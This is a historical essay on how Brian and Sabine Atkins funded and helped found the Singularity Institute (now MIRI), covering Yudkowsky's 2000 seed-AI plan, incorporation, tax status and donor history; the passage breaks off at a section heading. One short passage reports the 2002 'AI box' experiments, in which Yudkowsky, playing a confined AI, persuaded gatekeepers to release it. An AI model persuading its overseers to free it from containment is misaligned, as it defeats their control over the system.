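# Brian and Sabine Atkins and the founding of the Singularity Institute

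## How the Atkinses met Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what he wanted to build

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) is the former name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, and a couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it near Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. Yudkowsky did the research, and the Atkinses paid for it, housed him, and sat on the board of directors. They stopped funding the institute in November 2002, and it took its present name in 2013.

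Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known writers on the risks of AI, but the Atkinses did not become well known, and many accounts of the founding leave them out. Much of the evidence for their role comes from messages that they and Yudkowsky posted to public mailing lists at the time.

### The Extropians list

All three founders belonged to the Extropians list, the Extropy Institute's public email discussion list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits, especially ageing and death, and many were also libertarians. One of the two graduate students who started the Extropy Institute recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that they had no money, and dated the list's discussions from the early 1990s.

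The Singularity was one of the subjects they argued over. The founders used the word to mean the technological creation of intelligence greater than human. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularized the term, joined a discussion of it on the list in September 1998. The selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) from those two weeks of discussion has two by Vinge and two by Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19. One question they discussed was whether humans could understand minds so far above their own.

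Yudkowsky liked the list but thought it got nothing done. In April 1999 he started a smaller one for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999), his announcement to the Extropians, listed the complaints he kept hearing about the parent list: too little talk of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody in the conversation with the resources to act. So he wanted "Internet tycoons" among the members. Newcomers needed his approval, but he said the standards would vary with supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and very little money, so he expected to let in "any random millionaire" who thought the subject might be interesting.

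The same circle later had another list, SL4, for superintelligent AI and related subjects. The name is short for "shock level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could consider calmly.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, announced a document to the Extropians mailing list on 1 January 2000. It was so long that he offered it both as a single 403-kilobyte page and in pieces. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) laid out fourteen technical steps from a new programming language to what he called "Transcendence", with 2010 as the target date if work started soon. It also proposed an institution to do the work. He last changed the surviving version on 25 April 2001, so some of the wording may differ from the original.

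Yudkowsky used "Singularity" there both in the older sense given above and in a more specific one. As a goal, it meant the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure meant any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System.

The route was a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve its own design. It would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself to be somewhat more capable, use the added capability to redesign itself again, and continue until it passed the human level. Yudkowsky thought one program, Eurisko, came close to being an example. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written it about two decades earlier, and it had produced promising results in game-playing and circuit design. The source code was not available, so Yudkowsky had to work from Lenat's papers.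 From this one program, he drew the large inference that the main talent needed was the patience to write every feature a mind requires, "even if it's a bloody lot of work".

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to lead quickly to weapons that could wipe out humanity. His best guesses were that, at the current pace, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 or sooner, AI in 2020, and the copying of a human mind into a computer in 2040. Mind copying was too far behind to arrive before nanotechnology. He argued that AI could, because money and effort would speed it up easily, so the project had to bring it forward by ten years or more. Neither the weapons nor the seed AI had arrived by 2010.

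Yudkowsky wrote that if the alternative was extinction, people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. When Brian Atkins began paying him in the first half of 2000, the published argument for the work was that it should be done quickly. The institute later became known for arguing nearly the opposite, that nobody should build a smarter-than-human machine before knowing how to make it safe.

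Yudkowsky did not think that a private team could build the AI fast enough alone. He wanted volunteers to develop its core, "Aicore", as open-source software that anyone could read and improve, like Linux. Aicore would come with a programming language called Flare. Businesses would then adopt Aicore because it would help them write and debug software more cheaply. An industry would grow up around it and contribute improvements, and the final seed-AI project would draw on the results.

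A nonprofit, "the Singularity Institute", would pay for the prototype, maintain the legal and web infrastructure, and fund the last stage. Yudkowsky considered starting a company but rejected the idea because he thought success would take too long and investors would insist on keeping the code secret. He wanted 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities, so that donors could deduct their gifts and the institute could apply to foundations for grants.

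### What it would cost

Yudkowsky estimated that getting started would cost around $100,000, with $300,000 within reach so that the project could survive at least three years. That would pay for two full-time programmers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on Aicore. Legal fees for incorporating the charity would be between $1,000 and $15,000, and his best guess was $10,000. With about $30,000 in all, the project could launch in the hope that more money would come. With no money, a few part-time volunteers could make a slow start.

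He also sketched how the institute would grow, and attached no dates, because he expected each stage to begin whenever the money happened to turn up:

| Money | What Yudkowsky expected it to buy |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | A "skeleton" with charity status and a board, no staff and no office |
| Roughly $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Roughly $10 million | Development teams, paid writers, conventions, central offices |
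| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, supporting research, mass publicity, a small nanotechnology laboratory |

He warned that even the order of magnitude of these estimates was a guess, since he had found hardly any figures on what nonprofits cost to run. His only point of comparison was the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, which had spent $404,000 in 1997. The smaller estimates deserve more trust than the larger ones, because an outsider can estimate a few salaries and a lawyer's bill, but nobody had ever built a seed AI or could say what one would cost.

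Yudkowsky expected foundations to help fund the institute early on, but he thought the main strategy should be to find one donor wealthy enough that the institute could stop worrying about money. He pictured that donor in Silicon Valley. He wrote that without funding, he would soon have to work on the project very part-time.

### Who would run it

He did not want to run it himself. He thought a founder's job was to file the tax returns, phone foundations, talk to donors and give interviews, and he declared himself "extremely reluctant" to take that role even at the beginning. He saw his own job as writing Aicore. He therefore used the plan to invite anyone with the energy, charisma and organizational talent for the post to contact him, and he promised to consider imperfect candidates.

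He did expect to be a director, and he worried about who the other directors would be. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is nearly ready, and the board is made up of funders who thought the Singularity sounded cool but never came to terms with it. They lose their nerve or start meddling with the design. His remedy was to give staff the right to resign together and take the code with them, and to have the institute publish its accounts, including salaries, so that a breakaway group could set up again elsewhere.

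By the autumn of 2000, Brian Atkins, the institute's main funder, and his wife, Sabine, were both on its board. But Yudkowsky feared donors who did not take the Singularity seriously, and the Atkinses' own posts suggest that they did.

### A plan that aged quickly

Much of this lasted only months. Yudkowsky added a note near the top of the document saying that much of it had become obsolete since the institute's creation in July 2000. The institute no longer planned to develop its AI as open source, and an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. The long technical timeline had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI, designed by a private research team. The instructions for setting up an institute were no longer needed now that one existed. He attributed the change mostly to a better understanding of seed AI, which he thought might need fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the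 old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

So *The Plan to Singularity* is good evidence of what Yudkowsky was asking for when he found his backer, but not of what the institute then did. The change from an open-source project to a private team also made the Atkinses' money more important, because a private team needs somebody to pay it, while an open-source project can run on volunteers for a while.

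### Brian and Sabine Atkins

Sabine Atkins introduced herself to the Extropians list on 14 September 2000. In *Introducing another Atkins* (Sabine Atkins, 2000), she wrote that she had subscribed since the end of 1998 but had posted only a few messages, under her maiden name, Sabine Stoeckel. She came from Germany and had moved to the United States that July. She was a foreign language correspondent, which in Germany usually means someone who handles a firm's letters in other languages, not a journalist, and she was switching to web development and system administration. She added that she was one of the directors of the Singularity Institute.

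Sabine had met Brian Atkins on the list, in December 1998 by his account. Neither of them said in these posts when they first made contact with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky posted there often and conspicuously, and anyone who read the list as Sabine did would have come across him long before the plan appeared.

The subject line of her message was a joke about the arrival of another Atkins. Samantha Atkins, a software developer, had been posting on the SL4 list and had now joined the Extropians. When somebody there privately asked whether she was new, she said that she was, and that she was not related to Brian. Sabine greeted her warmly and remembered her from a session Yudkowsky had given on his plan. All three Atkinses appear in the archives, but Samantha was not one of the institute's founders.

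Three months earlier, a list member who had chosen to live on very little income had objected to Brian Atkins's view of what an Extropian should be, and asked what he was doing for the cause himself. Brian Atkins (2000), then 25, replied in *Re: Are you an extropian?*, posted on 8 June, that he had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute and hoped to give more. He said he spent most of his time on investments and had helped to start an Atlanta group of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. He was also "now supporting Eliezer's AI/Singularity research indefinitely".

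The money came from Hypermart.net, a web company that helped small businesses get online. Atkins wrote that he had founded and sold it in 1997 and 1998. The buyer, go2net, ran websites on personal finance, search, commerce and games. According to InternetNews' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (4 August 1998), Hypermart had over 60,000 member businesses, with some 400 more joining each day. It gave them free web hosting and sold an upgraded subscription. Hypermart kept growing under go2net, and a later InternetNews report, *Go2Net Signs Licensing Pact with Intershop*, gave a figure of more than 235,000.

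The companies did not disclose the price, but they said they would account for the deal as a pooling of interests, a method that American rules then reserved for mergers in which the buyer paid almost entirely in its own shares. Atkins probably received go2net stock, not cash, so how much he made would have depended on when he sold it. Any figure for his fortune would be a guess. In the same post he wrote that he had many public and private investments, and that as they grew he hoped to divert "larger and larger quantities of cash" to Extropian and Singularitarian efforts. His giving therefore depended on how those investments performed.

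Atkins's view of money was close to what Yudkowsky had been looking for. He told the other list member that having more money was generally good, partly because it let a person support worthwhile organizations. He denied thinking that only official institutions could do worthwhile research, and pointed out that he was funding some "non-institutional fringe research". Although he was not in Silicon Valley or offering a hundred million dollars, the two gifts he mentioned already came to a fifth of what Yudkowsky had said he needed to begin.

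Atkins did not say how much he was giving Yudkowsky or when the support began, so it may have started before 8 June. He was paying for the research at least six to seven weeks before any organization existed to receive the money. Yudkowsky had imagined that an institute might start as a skeleton and look for grants, or that a major donor might appear first, as Atkins did, and let it skip that stage. Until late July the arrangement was between individuals, with no board to oversee it and no tax deduction for the donor. The support was promised "indefinitely", but either side could have ended it.

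## How the institute was set up in law, 2000 to 2001

The institute began as a private arrangement between Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky. The founders incorporated it as a nonprofit in Georgia in late July 2000. It had a board and a website by September, and it announced its federal tax exemption on 8 April 2001. In its first weeks the institute could accept a gift from Atkins but, by Yudkowsky's account, could not legally ask anyone else for one.

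### Incorporation in Georgia

A nonprofit corporation begins when somebody files articles of incorporation with the state. This short document lists the corporation's name, its address and its registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf. The people who sign and file the articles are the incorporators, and Georgia requires only one.

Once the Georgia Secretary of State files the articles, the corporation is a legal person. It can open a bank account, sign contracts, own copyrights and be sued, and the people who run it are not normally liable for its debts. The Atkinses could now give money to an institute instead of to Yudkowsky. The money would belong to the institute, and its board would have to decide how to spend it, even if the donors sat on that board.

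Bylaws are a corporation's internal rules. They usually cover the number of directors, how the board chooses and removes them, how it votes and which officers it appoints. The Singularity Institute had both articles of incorporation and bylaws, and in 2005 Wikipedia's article on the institute offered readers the original documents.

According to the institute's website, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins ("then Sabine Stoeckel") and Yudkowsky incorporated the institute on 27 July 2000 under the Georgia Nonprofit Corporation Code. Issa Rice quotes this statement in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a public wiki.

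That statement does not prove that all three signed the articles, because people often use "incorporated by" loosely for those who set an organization up, and one signature would have been enough. The signature page of the articles would show who signed. An incorporator's legal role is brief and ends once the corporation has a board to run it.

Sabine was using the name Atkins by mid-September, but the words "then Sabine Stoeckel" suggest that she would have signed any papers in July as Stoeckel. Anyone who searches the July papers for the name Atkins may therefore find only Brian and wrongly conclude that Sabine had no part in the incorporation.

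### 22 July or 27 July?

Wikipedia's article on the institute, which a blogger reposted on 1 November 2005 under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives a different founding date. In that version, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins founded the institute in Atlanta on 22 July 2000. The institute's first tax return gives only "July 2000", so it doesn't settle which date is correct.

The institute was probably incorporated on 27 July 2000, the date it gives itself. The Wikipedia article gave 22 July as the date it was "founded", which could refer to a meeting or a signature. That day was a Saturday, when a state office would be unlikely to file anything, while 27 July was a Thursday. The founders may have signed the papers that weekend and the state may have filed them the following Thursday. Nobody has documented that sequence, but it would explain both dates. The filing date is the legal date of incorporation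 unless the articles specify a later one.

### Paying a fellow

The institute could now pay Yudkowsky, but it was unclear how to classify him. On 2 August, six days after the incorporation, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians in *Research Fellowship rules?* that several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees if it could, which left contractor and fellow. He thought "fellowship" fitted what he would be doing, and asked what paperwork it required, whether the institute should withhold tax from his payments, and whether he had to send in taxes himself every quarter.

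One list member warned Yudkowsky that the Internal Revenue Service would look at the substance of the relationship, not its label. Yudkowsky replied the same night that he knew this, had looked into the legal differences, and still thought "fellowship" was the best description until the institute had a project with several programmers. He used the title Research Fellow from then on. He was asking a mailing list about payroll tax in the institute's first week, which shows how little professional help the founders were using.

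### A board and a website

Brian Atkins was signing his posts "Director, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence" by 3 September, and Sabine described herself as a director on 14 September. Directors were members of the board that governed the nonprofit, and the title did not imply a salary or a manager's job. The tax return for 2000 should show who served as president, secretary or treasurer, because the form requires the names of officers as well as directors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for every year from 2000 to 2022.

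Atkins's signature on 3 September also included the address of the institute's website, singinst.org. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, first captured the site on 14 September. The institute had no public office and needed somewhere to publish its research and, later, to take donations. According to Rice's timeline, Yudkowsky declared much of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete on 1 September, five weeks after the incorporation.

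### What the institute could not yet do

Incorporation did not allow the institute to raise money from the public. In early August, during an argument on the Extropians list about defences against biological and nanotechnological weapons, Atkins suggested that the institute's approach of going straight to superhuman intelligence was better. He invited readers to "vote with your donation dollars" and said he gave to both the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute as a hedge.

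Yudkowsky stepped in with what he called a legal disclaimer. The institute could not legally solicit donations because it had not registered with the Georgia office that oversees charities, and that office had not returned his calls. The institute also did not have tax-exempt status yet. Another member, Michael Lorrey, told him that "you have to understand how to play the game".

Yudkowsky was right to treat state registration and federal tax exemption as separate problems. Georgia requires most charities to register before they ask the public for money, whatever their federal tax status. Federal exemption determines how the IRS treats the organization and its donors. The institute needed to deal with both before it could run an ordinary appeal. Meanwhile, its main funder, who was also a director, was publicly asking for donations.

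### The application and its result

Groups applied to the IRS for 501(c)(3) status on Form 1023. *ASF 1023*, the application from the Apache Software Foundation, another young software nonprofit, shows that the IRS asked corporations for a copy of their articles, evidence that the state had approved them, and a copy of their bylaws. So the founders had to incorporate before they could apply. They must have sent the application after 27 July 2000 and well before April 2001.

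The IRS checks that an applicant exists for purposes the law accepts, such as charity, education or science. It also requires that nobody in control take more than reasonable pay from the organization's income, and that its assets go to similar purposes if it closes.

On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced that the institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity and was accepting tax-deductible donations by check or PayPal (*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, 2001). He posted this just after midnight on a Sunday, so the IRS had presumably made its decision some days earlier.

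The new status had several effects:

- Donors who itemized their deductions could subtract their gifts from their taxable income, so a gift of $1,000 cost a donor in a 30 per cent tax bracket about $700.
- The institute owed no federal income tax on donations or on most other income connected with its work.
- It became a much easier recipient for grants from private foundations.
- It had to make its annual returns available to the public, including what it paid its directors and officers, as Yudkowsky had wanted.

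The exemption was probably also retroactive. The IRS normally treats a new charity as exempt from the day it was formed if it applies within 27 months, and the institute was approved in less than nine months. Gifts the Atkinses had made to the institute since 27 July 2000 could therefore qualify for a deduction.

Public charity status mattered for an institute with one main funder. US law divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations, which typically get their money from one person or family. Foundations face stricter rules, especially on dealings with their major donors. To count as a public charity by the usual test, an organization has to get about a third of its support from the public, and only a small part of any one donor's gifts counts towards that third.

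In 2001 the IRS generally gave new charities the benefit of the doubt for their first five years. The Atkinses could therefore provide most of the early money without the institute losing its classification, but over time it needed more donors. Yudkowsky had not expected broad support, and wrote in his plan that even institutions that ask for small donations typically get 80 per cent of their funding from a few large donors.

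### "We're here to build the superintelligence"

The institute's purpose came up on the Extropians list on 3 September 2000. Members had been joking about what to call people who believed in the Singularity, and one had proposed "Eliezerarians". Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist and writer, asked, more seriously, whether the institute meant to research the coming Singularity and find ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or whether it was exercising a belief system.

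"Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said that the point of rational debate was to choose a course of action, and that his group had analysed the matter far enough to know its course was significantly more promising than any other. He gave no evidence for that in the reply, and said that time was valuable.

Atkins, the institute's main funder, responded to Yudkowsky's blunt answer a little over two hours later. Atkins wrote that John Smart, who ran the website Singularity Watch, was doing the "other stuff", which he listed as spreading ideas, studying the Singularity and eventually holding conferences. From 2006 the institute held its own annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

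The Foresight Institute's notice of the tax exemption, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the same aim in April 2001. The Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass the human level. It was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

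### Friendly AI and the first stated purpose

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose designers have built its goals to be benevolent to people and to stay that way. The capital F marks it as a technical term, since a pleasant manner alone does not make an AI Friendly. A seed AI rewrites its own design, so each new version has to keep the goals of the one before.

Yudkowsky set out the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he released as a draft on 18 April 2001 and in full on 15 June. He argued that an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers gave it, so it would not become arrogant or competitive, or acquire empathy, on its own.

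On its returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its primary exempt purpose, the reason it claimed exemption, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Self-improving" refers to the seed AI in Yudkowsky's plan.

The word "Friendly" may be newer than the institute. A return for 2000 would normally be completed in 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI, whereas the plan he published in January 2000 had put speed first. Rice estimates that Yudkowsky realized sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The return is therefore good evidence of the institute's purpose by about the time it became tax-exempt, but weaker evidence of what the three founders intended in July 2000. The evidence for the aim of building the AI is stronger, because Yudkowsky stated that aim on the list within six weeks of the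 incorporation.

### When the purpose changed

The institute changed the wording on its returns in 2007. According to a later copy of the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute was founded to accelerate AI but had focused on the risks since 2005.

The earlier date is hard to reconcile with what the institute was doing. In April 2004, *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) reproduced a description of it as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". That June the institute published a kind of job description for seed AI programmers. The Wikipedia text from November 2005 still described its goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and implementing it as software, and mentioned a tentative plan to write the program in C++ or Java.

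Yudkowsky's attention may well have moved towards risk by 2005, when he was contributing chapters to a book on global catastrophes. But he saw making AI safe and building it as one project, so the institute could worry about dangerous AI and still intend to build a safe one itself. The better date for the change in its formal purpose is 2007.

The corporation the founders set up still exists as MIRI. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, lists a San Francisco address, Georgia as its legal home and 2000 as its year of formation. The purpose on that return is "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", which no longer commits MIRI to creating anything. In May 2024 it adopted a communications strategy aimed at halting the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

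## What the Atkinses paid for, and how their funding ended in 2002

In early November 2002, Brian Atkins announced on a public mailing list that he and Sabine could no longer pay. On 7 November, in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained what he now had to replace. This is the best description of what the Atkinses had given him.

### A stipend and free housing

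The Research Fellowship paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year. The Atkinses also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that a new backer would have to pay about $32,000 a year to leave him equally well off. He thought he could survive on $24,000 without the housing, but would probably have to give up things like going to conferences.

His guess works out to about $8,000 a year for housing, or $670 a month. That is a plausible rent, since the median rent in Georgia was a little above $600 a month in the 2000 census. But it is his own estimate of his living costs, made while he was asking for money.

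In his January 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had asked for around $100,000 to start with two full-time programmers. The Atkinses were paying for one full-time person, for about a third of that a year.

He used much of the time to write. According to the Wikipedia article that a blogger copied in 2005 as *Yudkowsky*, the institute published a short paper on Friendly AI and a much longer one on seed AI in May 2001, a month before the full *Creating Friendly AI*. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a planned book, followed in April 2002 and developed the seed AI theory further. It was still the institute's most detailed public version of the theory in late 2005.

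In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky also ran the first two "AI box" experiments. He played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Both gatekeepers did, according to Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

In July 2001 the institute launched a project to develop Flare, the programming language from the 2000 plan, under another programmer, Dmitriy Myshkin. It shelved the project within a year. According to the 2005 Wikipedia text, it did so because it had concluded that trying to solve AI with a new programming language showed ignorance of the theory.

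Opinions differ on the value of this work. Rice's timeline lists *Creating Friendly AI* among the key early texts of AI safety. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told the institute's staff in a February 2011 interview that he saw little impressive in their record. They answered that the institute had often changed course, and that Flare, for example, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky was judging the institute's first decade, not just the years the Atkinses funded.

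### The main fund and the rule about Yudkowsky's pay

The fellowship was separate from the institute's main fund, which had held donations from the public since April 2001. In his announcement, Atkins said that the couple's withdrawal should not affect the main fund or the institute's plans, and that only the fellowship would need new money.

Yudkowsky was a director of the institute as well as a Research Fellow. If the institute had paid him from general donations, the board he sat on would have been choosing to spend them on his living costs. So the institute used a donation for the fellowship only if the donor had specifically released it for that purpose.

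Yudkowsky made clear that this policy was voluntary, not a legal requirement. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 while deciding whether to donate. He found that the institute had described Yudkowsky's pay from 2002 to 2005 as grants for AI research, and had still noted that no public funds went into them because he was also an officer.

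The rule protected donors, but in November 2002 it also prevented the institute from using the money in its main fund to keep its only researcher at work. The institute did not announce a second researcher until June 2004.

Reinhart also found that the institute took in more than it spent in every year he looked at except 2008. These surpluses can be reconciled with Yudkowsky's appeal for help because, under the rule, the institute's largest cost could shrink when gifts to the fellowship dried up, while the main fund kept growing.

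### How much the Atkinses gave

Nobody has published a total, but the terms of the fellowship allow a rough estimate. Brian Atkins wrote on 8 June 2000 that he was already supporting Yudkowsky's research, and another donor took over the funding in November 2002. If the Atkinses paid for all 29 months from June 2000 to October 2002, their support came to $58,000 in cash at $2,000 a month, or about $77,000 at Yudkowsky's figure of $32,000 a year, which allows for the housing.

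Both sums assume a constant rate, but the only recorded rate is the final one. The real total would be lower if the stipend started smaller or if Yudkowsky moved onto the Atkinses' property after June 2000. It would be higher if the support began before June or if the couple also gave to the main fund. Such gifts seem likely, since both were directors, but neither sum includes them.

The institute's tax returns provide a check on how much the Atkinses gave. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) reserved the shorter 990-EZ for organizations with gross receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000. The institute filed the 990-EZ for 2000 and, according to Reinhart's list, for 2002, 2003 and 2004, all before the IRS raised those limits. So unless it used the wrong form, it received less than $100,000 in total in each of those four years. In that case, the Atkinses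 could have given some money to the main fund, but not several hundred thousand dollars in 2000 or 2002.

The check is weakest for 2000 and 2001, which contain 19 of the 29 months, because Reinhart had no figures for those years. MIRI lists returns for both, and the gifts received and grants paid reported on them could give a better figure than $58,000.

Even a complete set of returns would not settle the total, for several reasons:

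- The institute's books would leave out anything Atkins paid Yudkowsky before the incorporation. At the later rate, June and July come to about $4,000.
- The IRS tells charities not to count the free use of property as income, so the housing should not appear at all.
- The public copy of a charity's return does not have to name its donors, so it might not separate the Atkinses' gifts from other people's.

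The estimate is consistent with the couple's absence from MIRI's list of its largest contributors, which starts at $500,000. They would have given perhaps 15 per cent of that.

### The announcement of November 2002

Brian Atkins said the couple were stopping because of "a long series of personal financial issues", which he did not describe. He stressed that this was the only reason and that they still thought the institute well worth helping. He said they would go on supporting it in other ways and would both stay on the board of directors. In June 2000 he had described his support as indefinite, and it lasted nearly two and a half years.

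Yudkowsky's reply shows no sign of a quarrel. He quoted the announcement and first reassured people that he was not in immediate jeopardy. He had some savings, and a previous major donor to the institute, whom he did not name, had made a stopgap contribution to cover his fellowship for four months from November, which would have been $8,000 at the old rate. So the Atkinses were not the institute's only large donors, even in 2002.

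He had no funding arranged after February 2003. If no money came, he would work full-time until his savings reached "a danger point", then look for a job that left him enough mental energy to do some work on the Singularity. He said he would consider that a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

### Looking for a new backer

Yudkowsky asked the list for specific kinds of funding leads. In the 2000 plan he had expected foundations to help early on, but by 2002 he thought most big private foundations were poor prospects. In his view, they defined their interests too narrowly for an unusual project, took many months to decide, and were run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other".

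He did see some ways to raise money. The institute now had a specific project that needed money at once, which foundations find easier to support than a general cause. He had asked somebody to consider nominating him to Ashoka, which supports social entrepreneurs, and begged readers not to flood it with more nominations. He also wanted to hear about small foundations and funds where one or two founders could decide quickly. But he thought an individual donor was the most likely source, and asked people to approach anyone they knew who might be both reachable and interested, adding that suggesting Bill Gates would not help.

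He was right about individuals. An early version of the institute's website, which Rice quotes, gives individual donors as its only source of funds.

It is unclear who supported Yudkowsky in 2003. Reinhart found a grant to him on that year's return, but the stopgap ran until the end of February, so the grant may cover only January and February. Yudkowsky evidently kept working full-time, since the 2005 Wikipedia text describes Tyler Emerson, appointed executive director in March 2004, as the institute's second full-time employee. He may have lived on his savings, as he had planned, or on gifts from unnamed people.

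Emerson, whose specialities included fundraising, soon began to publish what the institute received. In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, he thanked the donors of March and April 2004 and listed the amount each had given (Emerson, 2004). Edwin Evans gave $7,000, the next largest gift was $1,200, and two people gave $200 each. Five others gave between $10 and $150 every month, for a total of $280.

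Including two months of the regular gifts, this comes to about $9,200, three-quarters of it from Evans. The monthly donors together were giving $3,360 a year, 14 per cent of the stipend the Atkinses had paid. Small gifts could not replace the Atkinses' funding, and most of them could have gone toward Yudkowsky's pay only if the donors had said so.

So Emerson also announced an appeal for the fellowship alone. He asked major donors to pledge $10,000, which the institute would use to match other people's gifts over 90 days, raising up to $20,000 in all. All the money would go towards what he called "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Jason Joachim, one of the monthly donors, made the first pledge, of $2,000.

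The appeal ran from July to October 2004 and raised more than Emerson had aimed for. The total was $35,000, according to the 2005 Wikipedia text, enough for about 13 months at the $32,000 a year Yudkowsky had named in 2002. This is the first evidence since the Atkinses' funding ended that he regained roughly the income he had lost, though only briefly. The institute's reserves were still small, with a balance of about $32,000 at the end of the year, according to Reinhart's figures.

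### Had funding doubled every year?

The same Wikipedia text describes 2002 much more favorably, as the institute's best year yet, with funding having doubled every year since the founding. It gives no figures and does not mention that the couple who paid for the research had stopped in November.

The claim could be true up to 2002, but it would not mean much. If the Atkinses paid the stipend through the institute from August 2000, the fellowship would have brought in $10,000 in 2000, $24,000 in 2001, and $24,000 in 2002, including the stopgap for November and December. The amount would have more than doubled from 2000 to 2001 only because the institute existed for five months of 2000.

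For the Institute's income to double again in 2002, other gifts would have had to bring the total to at least $48,000, which is possible given the donations to its main fund.

However, the doubling cannot have continued until the article appeared in 2005. Income would have had to rise from $48,000 in 2002 to $96,000 in 2003 and $192,000 in 2004, but the institute filed the short form for 2004, which means it took in less than $100,000. Reinhart, who worked from the returns, describes donations as growing steadily at first and not jumping until 2006.

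By 2010 an editor had tagged the Wikipedia article as needing more reliable references. The April 2011 copy, *Singularity Institute* (2011), no longer includes the claim about doubling in its passage on 2002.

### Peter Thiel's money

In February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. Within a year Yudkowsky had the kind of Silicon Valley donor he had pictured in 2000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. If donors took up the whole offer, as Rice's timeline implies, the institute raised $200,000 in two months. Thiel's half would have been more than even the higher estimate of what the Atkinses gave over 29 months.

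Thiel joined the institute's advisory board a few days before the offer closed. Unlike the Atkinses, he was not on the board of directors, so he did not have to help govern the institute he was funding.

The larger income changed how the institute paid Yudkowsky, and from 2006 it reported his pay as a salary instead of grants. Reinhart found that officers' pay also rose sharply that year. The fellowship that the Atkinses had started in 2000 was over, at least on paper, and the institute had presumably stopped separating his pay from its general income.

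Matching offers became the institute's usual way of raising money. The weblog Boing Boing announced a much larger one in May 2007, in Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), and Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* carried the appeal for 2010. Some of the people who had helped in 2004 were still giving:

| Campaign | Who backed it | Matching offer or target |
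|---|---|---|
| July to October 2004 | Jason Joachim and other donors | $10,000 |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Peter Thiel | $100,000 |
| From May 2007 | Peter Thiel | $400,000 |
| Until February 2010 | Edwin Evans, Jason Joachim and three others | $100,000 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans | $125,000 |

Thiel gave only part of the $400,000. Reinhart lists $125,000 from him in 2007, along with $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Evans, who had given $7,000 in the spring of 2004, eventually gave more than $500,000 in total and is on MIRI's list of its largest contributors.

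Reinhart had expected to find many small donors behind the institute, but found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of its money. Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 are consistent with this. The staff told him that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The institute had gone from depending on one couple to depending on a handful of richer people, though losing any one of them would no longer have ended all of its research.

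It was also spending about $500,000 a year by then, including $80,000 on Yudkowsky's salary. At that pace, the $58,000 in cash that the Atkinses probably gave would have lasted six weeks. But the institute still supported some people the way the Atkinses had, and in 2011 three of its staff and fellows were living on room, board and $1,500 a month. In 2024 the institute spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and at that rate $58,000 would have lasted about three days.

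## What the Atkinses did as directors

In November 2002, Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer pay for the fellowship but would both stay on the board. A nonprofit's directors vote on its budget and choose who runs it, but they need not do its daily work. Brian seems to have seen his role that way. On 6 November 2000, he told the Extropians that he thought about the project's dangers every day, even though he was "not even involved in the day to day work".

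### Offices, pay and time on the board

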